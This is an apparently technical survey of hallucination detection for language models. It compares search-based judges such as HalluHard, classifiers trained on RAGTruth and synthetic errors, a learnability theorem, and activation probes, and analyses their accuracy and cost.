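Fan and colleagues use a claim about SimpleQA to show why two verdicts are needed. A model wrote that the benchmark covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the benchmark's reference answers should not change over time, according to the paper. Most of the sentence is right, and a reader who looked up only the title would probably accept it.

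The judge accepts a legal citation only if everything the model wrote matches the record, including the names of the parties, the volume, the page, the court and the year. A wrong year fails even if it is obvious which case the model meant. The judge also treats partial support as no support. If a model describes a ruling with three correct details and one wrong one, HalluHard counts one hallucination, whereas FActScore would probably split the description into four claims and score it 75%. A HalluHard rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of the information is false.

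The rate itself is a simple fraction:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge extracted and could verify

### Agreement with two postgraduates

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to independently extract and check the claims in ten answers to research questions. The students labelled more than 120 claims. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges, including an OpenAI model that plans its own web searches, with the labels the students had agreed on.

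| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI search agent with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges did well at checking whether a source exists, which often takes only a title and a list of authors. SAFE, which sees only snippets, scored within four points of the best judge on this task. All three did worse at checking whether the source supports the claim. The judge that opens documents did best on that task, which would make sense if snippets leave out evidence.

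However, the evidence for this ranking is limited. With about 120 claims, chance alone could move each figure by roughly six points in either direction, and perhaps by more, since claims from the same answer are not independent. The new judge led OpenAI's agent by about four claims and SAFE by about seven. All the answers were about research, so the comparison doesn't show how the judge performs on court rulings or clinical guidelines.

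The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on how many of the claims were unsound. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, the HalluHard judge found that 83.9% of its claims lacked support in the cited source. If the ten answers had the same share of unsound claims, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the students about 84% of the time, which is better than SAFE and nearly as good as OpenAI's agent. Agreement of 88% would be much more impressive on a more even mixture of sound and unsound claims.

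The students' work took "around 10 hours for both annotators". Each student spent about five minutes on a claim if that means ten hours each, or about two and a half minutes if it means ten hours together. The freelancers who checked biographies for the FActScore study needed only about 15 seconds per claim. The students were slower because they had to understand an academic paper before they could tell whether it supported a claim. The specialists in the DeepFact study took longer still, about 25 minutes per claim over several rounds of checking.

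### Time and money

The searches used to judge the ten answers cost about $0.11, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim. This excludes the only other cost, running GPT-5-mini-thinking, so the 1.1 cents per answer isn't comparable to BAFE's 6.7 cents or SAFE's 49, which cover both. Fan and colleagues report that their judge costs about a third as much as OpenAI's search agent and takes roughly as long. Since the difference in agreement was small, the lower price is the stronger reason to prefer their judge.

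In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each field and judged five random claims from each answer. With three answers per conversation, that is as many as 4,500 claims for each model. One person working at the students' pace would need between about 190 and 375 hours to check them. Even with an automatic judge, Fan and colleagues used only a sample of the questions to control costs.

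Sampling claims is enough to compare models, but not to tell whether a particular answer is safe to use. The ten answers that the students checked contained about 12 claims each, so sampling five claims per answer would leave more than half unchecked.

At these prices, a service that gives a million answers a day would pay about $67,000 a day to check every claim with BAFE, or $493,000 with SAFE, if its answers resembled the biographies. Nearly all of this is cost per check, which does not fall with volume. Checking is also slow, and few users would wait seven minutes for an answer, let alone half an hour. A developer can shorten the wait by checking many claims at once, but still has to pay for the same number of searches and model calls.

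### Hallucination rates with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested 17 model configurations. Average hallucination rates ranged from 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, a small model without search. The table gives the rates, in percent, for the two models that did best with web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
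|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The HalluHard website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, rounds the rate to about 30% for both models with search, which understates the rate for GPT-5.2. The newest models in the paper date from December 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

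Search reduced invented references much more reliably than it reduced misstatements of real sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with an invented reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% when it could search, but the share that misstated a real source barely changed, from 47.2% to 46.2%. For Opus 4.5, invented references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and misstatements fell by half, from 45.4% to 22.6%. The misstatement figures are the total rates in the table minus the shares with invented references.

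Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the models cannot open PDFs from the links that their searches return. GPT more often cites research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, while Claude more often cites encyclopedic pages, which it can read. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to report correctly, and perhaps also easier for the judge to check.

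The judge's mistakes also add uncertainty. It disagreed with the students about whether a source supported a claim in about 12% of cases. If it erred at that rate throughout, always in the same direction, a measured hallucination rate of 30% could be as low as 18% or as high as 42% by human judgement. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, as they did for FActScore. The gap between Opus 4.5 with and without search is too large to come from the judge's errors alone, but a gap of a few points between two models could.

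In law, research and medicine, the rates also rose over the course of a conversation. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes because each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. If so, catching a wrong reference early would prevent some later errors, provided the check finishes before the user asks the next question.

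### Sources that a web search cannot reach

A search-based judge can only check a claim against documents it can find and open. When a page is blocked or fails to load, the judge is supposed to record a technical problem instead of a hallucination under HalluHard's rules, and the claim is left out of the hallucination rate. A paywall can have the same effect. But some paywalled pages load normally and show only an abstract, so the judge may well conclude that the source does not support a detail that appears later in the text.

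The rules are harsher when the judge finds nothing. A legal citation can pass only if the authority exists online, so a ruling available only in a printed volume would count as invented. The judge cannot tell a source that doesn't exist from one that the search engine has not indexed.

The judge also could not open links from the service that Google's Gemini models use to search the web, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search. The benchmark therefore has no figures for the setup in which Gemini would probably have done best.

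Private and very recent information is even harder to check. The web has no page on what a company decided at an internal meeting or what a patient's scan showed. Sending such a claim to a search engine also discloses it to an outside company, which many hospitals and law firms would not allow. News may take time to appear in search results, and older pages may contradict it. HalluHard does not test very recent information, because its research papers and medical guidelines date from 2023 or earlier. Fan and colleagues chose older material so that the models were likely to have seen it in training.

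A related difficulty is that models guess most about obscure subjects, for which a search engine also finds the fewest pages. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer when the item was invented but tended to guess when it was real and obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that models have seen just enough about the real items to attempt an answer.

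Computer code needs a different procedure altogether. A program may call a function that the same answer defined a few lines earlier, and a search for that function on the web would find nothing. Judging the call as a separate claim would therefore produce false alarms. Fan and colleagues instead give a whole answer to GPT-5-mini with web search and ask it to look for three kinds of error:

- commands that install software packages or versions that don't exist
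- imports of packages or functions that don't exist
- calls to invented functions, or to real functions with invented settings

The Python library pandas has no function called `read_jsonl`, although the name looks plausible. If the judge is given only the model's latest answer, it could mistake a function the model defined in an earlier answer for an invented one.

In coding, a single error of any kind marks the whole answer as hallucinated, so the coding rates are per answer, while the rates for the other fields are per claim. If an answer contained ten imports and calls, and each had an independent 3.4% chance of being wrong, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error. That 29% is Opus 4.5's coding rate with search, and it looks almost identical to the model's rates in research and medicine. The averages in the table combine the two kinds of rate with equal weight, so they are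 useful for ranking models but do not give the chance that a particular statement is wrong.

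## Text classifiers trained on the RAGTruth annotations

Many applications can skip the web search because they already have the relevant text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, and the language model is supposed to answer from them alone. The checker only has to compare the answer with those documents. A small classifier can learn to do this from labelled examples, and most of the expense is in producing the labels.

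### What the annotators marked

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, assembled a large collection of such labels. They gave six language models the same 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and the inputs covered three tasks:

- 989 everyday questions, each with three passages from the web
- 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife venues, with customer reviews, to turn into a description
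- 943 news articles to summarize

Annotators hired from a professional vendor at $25 an hour marked the words in each answer that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. According to one source, weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy are good for ultrasound pictures and weeks 24 to 30 are best. A model's answer put the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32, and the annotators marked that phrase.

The RAGTruth annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans, and 43.1% of answers contained at least one. The rate was 68.6% for the venue descriptions and about 30% for the other tasks. Models often misread the structured records, for example by treating an empty field as a "no".

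Two annotators independently labelled each answer in RAGTruth. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, and 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated. A third review settled large differences.

Annotators can agree and still miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 question-answering and summarization test examples raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard or from dividing long spans, but a tenfold difference suggests that the original annotators missed many errors. When a detector flags one of these errors, it counts as a false alarm, so published precision figures may be too low, especially for detectors that flag a lot.

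### From labels to a score for each token

Niu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-13B (continued its training) on the annotated answers. Given a document and an answer, the finetuned model writes out the hallucinated spans. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses a much smaller model based on ModernBERT, an encoder. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers that also reflects the tokens before and after it, and does not write any text.

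LettuceDetect takes in the documents, the question and the answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. A final layer converts the numbers for each answer token into a probability p that the token is hallucinated. In training, the label y is 1 for tokens inside a marked span and 0 for the rest, and the program adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The sum covers only the answer's tokens, since the documents and the question have no labels. In use, the program joins neighbouring tokens whose probability is above 0.5 into a span and highlights it. An answer with any highlighted span counts as hallucinated.

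The table gives F1 scores on the 2,700 answers that Niu and colleagues set aside for testing. The first four columns are for whole answers, and the last measures how well the highlighted characters overlap with the annotators' spans.

| Detector | Questions | Venue descriptions | News summaries | All answers | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
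| Luna (encoder, labels from GPT-4) | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 | – |
| Finetuned Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| RAG-HAT (finetuned Llama 3 8B) | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | – |

GPT-4-turbo scored badly because it flagged too many answers. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but fewer than half of its flags were right. On the venue descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, close to the share of those descriptions that contain errors, so it must have flagged nearly all of them. Its F1 score on them, 78.3, is about what flagging every description would produce.

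LettuceDetect did slightly better than Llama-2-13B with about a thirtieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 396 million. It checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor (GPU), so a million answers would take about five to nine hours. The span scores are less comparable because Kovács and Recski had to write their own program to compute them.

Even the better detectors miss many hallucinations. Niu and colleagues used their finetuned model to choose between two answers to the same input, one from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral. Answers chosen at random contained a hallucination marked by the annotators 52.4% of the time. When they accepted only answers in which the model detected no hallucinated span, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 of the 450 inputs had no acceptable answer.

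All these detectors need the supplied document, and they check only whether a response is faithful to it, not whether the document is true. Niu and colleagues deliberately counted a statement as hallucinated if the source did not mention it, even if it might be true, such as the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They gave these spans an extra label so that other users can treat them differently.

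### Synthetic training errors

A cheaper way to get training examples is to generate the errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) did this mainly by removing evidence instead of altering claims. In one of its two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "The museum is older than the library", these might be "The museum opened in 1910" and "The library opened in 1925". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives an example of a supported claim. For an unsupported claim, it writes the document again without one of the sentences, such as the one about the library. GPT-4 also checks that the rest of the material doesn't establish the fact in some other way.

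The second method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, a program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which parts of the summary the remaining text still supports. The same claim therefore appears with documents that support it and with nearly identical documents that don't, so the classifier cannot learn to recognize errors by their wording.

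The developers trained the model on 14,000 examples produced by the two methods and 21,000 from ANLI, an older collection of labelled sentence pairs. They tested the model, which has 770 million parameters, on ten collections of human-labelled claims. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The developers advertised this as a 400-fold saving, which was accurate at GPT-4's 2024 price but is a poor guide to the saving over current models. They found that splitting sentences into atomic claims before checking them did not reliably help and raised the cost two to four times.

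At MiniCheck's assumed price of $0.80 per GPU hour, LettuceDetect could check a million answers for less than $10. The Wikipedia and web checker BAFE would cost about $67,000 for the same number, although it also has to find its own evidence. Human labels add a large fixed cost. If an annotator needed three minutes per answer, labelling all the RAGTruth answers twice would take nearly 1,800 hours and cost about $44,000. A new detector that needed this much labelling would become less expensive overall than a judge costing 0.8 cents per check, as GPT-4 did in the MiniCheck test, after about 5.4 million checks. A team that can use the published labels avoids the labelling cost.

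Synthetic errors can be misleadingly easy to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) finetuned classifiers on several collections. Their classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors came from a model instructed to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on natural errors from RAGTruth and their own collection, TRIVIA+. They add that a model told to hallucinate sometimes fails to, and that the supposedly sound answers may contain natural errors, so such labels are less reliable than they seem.

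Although this result makes synthetic errors a poor test, they can still be useful for training. MiniCheck trained partly on synthetic examples and did well on claims whose errors nobody had planted. In the table above, LettuceDetect, which trained on human labels, beats Luna by 13.8 points. It also uses a newer encoder and trained on the same three tasks as the test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the human labels.

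A compromise is to collect natural errors and have a model label them. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, asked four language models about facts too recent for their training data, and left the necessary passage out of half the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked the unsupported tokens in 18,492 answers. On a sample of 100 answers, its classifications matched a human annotator's with an F1 of 95.4%. Ridder and colleagues call this check preliminary because it used only one annotator, who judged whole answers rather than individual tokens.

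### Similar F1 scores from different mistakes

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, trained an even smaller encoder, RoBERTa, on RAGTruth. The collection has six answers to each input, so they could usually pair a faithful answer with a hallucinated one. Their method turns the document and both answers into embeddings and adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

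penalty = max(0, α + d(document, faithful answer) − d(document, hallucinated answer))

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero once the hallucinated answer is farther from the document than the faithful one by at least α. This contrastive training raised RoBERTa's F1 from 66.8 to 69.5. GPT-4o scored 68.8 as a judge and took 2 seconds per answer, about 67 times as long as RoBERTa. RoBERTa did better than GPT-4o on questions and venue descriptions but much worse on news summaries (41.4 against 63.6), which Yamada and Arase attribute to the difficulty of comparing a long article with a short text.

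GPT-4o and RoBERTa have almost equal F1 scores, but GPT-4o misses more hallucinations and RoBERTa raises more false alarms. Of the 2,208 answers in the test, 901 contained hallucinations. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o missed about 385 of these and raised 82 false alarms, while RoBERTa missed about 150 and raised about 500. RoBERTa's false positive rate was therefore 38%, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. If only 5% of answers contained hallucinations and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, about a third of GPT-4o's flags would be correct, compared with a tenth of RoBERTa's. A developer whose model rarely hallucinates would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o despite its lower F1.

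### Newer models, other subjects and other languages

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers in RAGTruth but only 7% of the spans marked as hallucinated, so a detector trained on it learns almost entirely from the mistakes of weaker models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In a test by Yamada and Arase, RoBERTa's F1 was between 69 and 80 on answers from the Llama and Mistral models, 17 on those from GPT-3.5 and 16 on those from GPT-4. F1 falls when errors are rare, and only about a tenth of the GPT answers contained one. But RoBERTa did no better than flagging every GPT answer, which would have scored 19 and 17. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did no better either, scoring 18 and 14. The GPT scores rest on fewer than 40 hallucinated answers from each model, and the answers came from 2023 systems.

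Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, found a similar drop for stronger judges. They generated answers about company financial reports with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6b, and with GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, caught 86% of the hallucinated answers from the small model and 40% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 caught 93% and 66%. However, the labels started from LettuceDetect's output, and Tan and colleagues kept an answer if at least one of two other language models agreed. If LettuceDetect wrongly flags more of GPT-4.1 mini's text, the judges would be marked as missing errors that aren't there.

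Detectors can sometimes transfer between models of similar ability. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on GPT-4o-mini's answers to math problems. The detector also worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because of its results on programming tasks, the developers called for broader training data.

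Detectors often transfer less well to a new subject than to a new language model. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, report that existing detectors do well on the kind of data they were trained on and poorly on other data. Detectors that read a model's activations have the same problem. None of those tested in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) did better than chance on unfamiliar data.

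Classifiers do better when they are trained on new labels from the target field. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, entered a contest to classify claims about scientific abstracts as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The combined vote of three finetuned encoders scored an F1 of 0.60, against 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1. One of the encoders scored 0.57 when its training examples were chosen in the same way as the test set, and 0.50 when they were chosen differently.

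The comparison put language models used as judges at a disadvantage, because its test set contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had initially disagreed. Schopf and colleagues also found near-identical claims with different labels, and suggest that the finetuned encoders did better partly because they had learned the annotators' habits. A good score on such a test partly measures agreement with one group of annotators.

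MiniCheck was trained only on English, and developers have trained new detectors for other languages. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) used RAGTruth to train three encoders that support Turkish, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used synthetic errors to extend the LettuceDetect approach to Danish and Icelandic.

Documents have also become longer. The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens, while the longest document in TRIVIA+ has 94,000 characters, several times what LettuceDetect can process at once. General models have also become better judges. Chen and colleagues found a simple judge prompt competitive with finetuned detectors, contrary to the 2024 RAGTruth results. The classifiers' remaining advantages are mostly price and speed. Researchers still use RAGTruth, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*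 (2026), although the dataset's answers come from models that are now three years old.

### A theorem about learning from correct examples

Correct statements are much easier to collect than labelled errors, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in a certain formal setting, a detector usually cannot learn from correct statements alone.

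Each possible world is represented by a "language", the set of all statements that are true in it. The detector knows a numbered list of candidate languages, and an opponent picks the true one, K, from that list. The opponent also picks a set G, which stands for everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step, the opponent reveals one statement from K, and must eventually reveal them all. The detector may ask whether particular statements belong to G, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct after some finite number of steps, even if it never knows that it has reached that point.

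A small example shows how a detector can fail. Let the statements be the positive whole numbers, and let K, the set of correct statements, be either {1, …, n} for some n or the set of all the numbers. Suppose the model can output every number, so it is free of hallucinations only if K is the full set. An opponent reveals members of K to the detector, starting with 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point, say after 50, the detector must answer "no hallucinations", or it would fail if K were the full set. The opponent then repeats 50 until the detector changes its answer, which it must do because K could be {1, …, 50}. The opponent continues with 51 and does the same each time the detector answers "no hallucinations". The detector therefore never settles on an answer, even though the opponent eventually reveals every number and "no hallucinations" was correct.

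True statements can never rule out a candidate that contains all of K and more. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out K from the same statements. If a learner can do this, the detector identifies K and then checks whether G contains anything outside it. Conversely, if detection is possible, a learner can run the detector on each candidate as if it were the model's output. The detector eventually rejects the candidates that contain anything outside K, and the revealed statements eliminate those that lack part of K.

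Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections allow a learner to identify K. Each candidate must have a finite set of statements that does not fit inside any smaller candidate contained in it. In the example above, the set of all whole numbers fails this condition because any finite set of numbers fits inside some {1, …, n}.

Karbasi and colleagues say that few collections meet the condition, but the one they use as an illustration does. Its candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A detector exists for this collection because the smallest number revealed eventually identifies K. If that number is 2, for example, K is the even numbers. They state that no detector exists, but this error does not affect their theorem.

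In the second version of the game, labelled errors remove the obstacle. The opponent goes through every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. The detector checks whether the model can output each false statement, and reports hallucinations as soon as it finds one that the model can. This works for every numbered list of candidates, because any false statement the model can output will eventually come up. The detector doesn't need to generalize, since it only looks up labels. A classifier trained on RAGTruth does have to generalize, from 14,289 marked spans to text that nobody has labelled.

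Users want to know which of a model's statements are false, but the theorem concerns only whether a model ever produces a false statement, which is already known for current models. Failure in the limit doesn't rule out a detector that is right 95% of the time. The formal detector also has no access to a source document or to how often the model gives each answer, so the result doesn't cover faithfulness checks or methods that compare samples.

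The setting otherwise favours the detector, with unlimited computing power and no mistakes in the examples, and Karbasi and colleagues argue that real conditions can only be harder. Their result is a good reason to doubt a detector trained only on true statements. They also call expert feedback essential, but the proof requires only correct labels, from any source. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it still works when labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that systematic labelling mistakes, the kind that people and machine judges tend to make on difficult answers, substantially reduced detectors' performance.

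## Probes trained to detect invented entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search, instead of people, to label the names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers. They then trained probes, which read a model's activations, to predict those labels. They paid for searches only while making the training data, because the finished probe scores each token as the model writes it without consulting an outside source.

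### Labels from web search

A probe needs a label for every token. FActScore and SAFE rewrite an answer as atomic claims, which no longer line up with the tokens the model produced. Obeso and colleagues therefore labelled entities: people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and references. Each entity occupies specific tokens, and a probe can score it as soon as it appears, without waiting for the end of the sentence, when a claim would be complete.

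The researchers started from the 2,280 prompts in LongFact and wrote a collection ten times larger, LongFact++, which covers specialized topics, biographies, requests for citations and landmark American court cases. They avoided obscure cases because models mostly refused to discuss them, and refusals contain few errors for a probe to learn from. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, which encouraged errors.

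Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels count as hallucinated. An entity must also be correct in context, so a real judge credited with someone else's ruling should count as hallucinated. Claude sometimes hallucinated too. For example, it might flag the sum that Accel Partners invested in Facebook as wrong when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. A program therefore discarded every label whose text did not match the answer word for word.

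The definition of an entity was loose in practice. The median span was five tokens, but some spans were whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are both real, so only the connection between them can be false. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and describe them as their method's main gap, because there is often no single invented word to mark.

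Labelling one long answer took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. The main probes, for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, trained on about 25,000 answers. About 22,000 were long: 8,000 from each Llama model and 2,000 each from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The other 3,000 were short answers to trivia questions, which a model could grade against the known answers. At $0.70 each, the long answers would have cost about $15,400 to label, and the test answers about $9,000 more. The Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models also each got a probe trained on only that model's 2,000 answers, which would have cost about $1,400 to label.

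This costs more per answer than the $0.49 SAFE costs to check a biography. But $15,400 would pay for only about 230,000 checks with BAFE, and $1,400 for about 21,000. Above those numbers, a probe costs less, provided that its users can accept its errors. Others can also avoid the expense because the labels are public. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reused them to train probes with several layers, and reported better scores than with a linear probe.

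### One score for each token

The linear probe reads the hidden state h of token i, the several thousand activations that represent the token at one layer, about 95% of the way through the model. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p_i is the estimated probability that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity. The model already computes the hidden state to generate its next token, so the check adds almost no computation.

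An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it:

score of entity s = max p_i, over all tokens i in s

An error often sits in one token, so averaging a probe's scores over a phrase can hide it. If a model writes "born in 2002" about somebody born in 2001, only the token "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe scores the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.90. Their average is 0.27, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.90.

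Training applies the same rule gradually:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss pushes up the score of every token in a hallucinated entity, and it gives tokens inside any labelled entity ten times the weight of ordinary text. The span loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so a hallucinated entity needs just one high score, while every token in a supported entity must score low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts the emphasis from the token loss to the span loss. The probe therefore learns from many tokens at first and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

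A second version of the probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable numbers inserted into the layers below it. These change the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they also change the model's output. With the default settings, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted Llama-3.1-8B better than the original in only 34.4% of comparisons, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities largely solved this problem. The adapted model was then rated better in 52.8% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. Obeso and colleagues recommend the penalty, although most of their published results use the default settings.

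### How many labels are right

A human annotator who had not seen Claude's labels agreed with them on 42 of 50 entities (84%), so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The annotator saw only entities that Claude had picked out, and so could not find the ones it had missed.

To measure how many errors Claude misses, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, in 100 of them. Claude caught 729, a recall of 80.6%. It correctly labelled every planted error it checked, but missed the other 175 because it never selected them for checking. It also labelled 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text as hallucinated.

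If 200 of 1,000 entities are wrong, Claude would at these rates label 161 of them as hallucinated, along with 126 of the 800 sound ones. Only 56% of its 287 "hallucinated" labels would be right. That figure would rise to 77% if 40% of the entities were wrong, which is possible with prompts that invite errors. With 20% wrong, it would be 61% if Claude overlooks sound entities as often as wrong ones. Claude probably makes more mistakes in labeling ordinary answers than facts from Wikipedia, which are easy to look up.

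The noise affects the test scores too, because Claude labelled the long test answers in the same way. The AUC therefore measures agreement with Claude's labels, some of which are wrong. In the 20% case, a detector that classified every entity correctly would get an AUC of about 0.78, because it would score the 126 mislabelled entities the same as other sound ones. The probes score between 0.85 and 0.91 on long answers, so either more than 20% of the entities were wrong, or the probes have also learned to recognize sound details that Claude could not confirm. The second explanation is plausible because Claude had instructions to be sceptical of obscure claims.

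Relabelling 224 test answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 raised the AUC by about 0.01. This suggests the choice of annotator matters little, but two models from one company, given the same instructions, may well make the same mistakes.

### Results against semantic entropy

The table gives AUCs for the two main models. Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and with token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. The questions in LongFact and in HealthBench, a medical dataset, require long answers. TriviaQA questions require short answers, and MATH problems require worked solutions.

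| Test and model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama 70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, Llama 8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, Llama 70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
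| MATH, Llama 8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, Llama 70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the probes detect hallucinated entities much better than semantic entropy does. At a false positive rate of 10% on LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model finds 65% of the hallucinated entities, the version with adapters finds 72%, and semantic entropy finds 39%. However, this compares a trained method with an untrained one, and semantic entropy was designed for short answers. To use it on a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten short continuations. A model can often continue a paragraph in several correct ways, so the continuations may vary even when it has learned all the relevant facts.

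The gap between linear probes and entropy measures shrinks when the question determines what the answer must be about. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, token entropy beats the linear probe, finding 86% of the errors at a 10% false positive rate compared with the probe's 76%. On MATH, semantic entropy scores 0.007 higher than the 8B model's linear probe. The TriviaQA test is also easier than it looks because it includes only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none.

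The probes were not trained on HealthBench answers but do as well on them as on LongFact. This is an easy test, because LongFact++ has medical topics and Claude labelled both sets. The MATH result is more surprising, because the probes had seen no mathematics in training and a solution has no entities to score. Each solution's score was instead the highest score of any token in it.

Asking a model whether a sentence it wrote contained a hallucination worked moderately well for trivia (AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68). Finetuning the models for this task barely helped. Their activations evidently contain information that a yes-or-no question does not elicit.

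*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that probes beat sampling methods, but some of the margins are hard to trust. On HaluEval, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.997, while the sampling methods were close to guessing. However, text classifiers detect HaluEval's artificial errors almost as well as the probes do. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probes scored 0.904 to 0.925. A small neural network never beat a linear probe by more than 0.01, so the extra layers may add little.

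### Transfer between answer lengths and models

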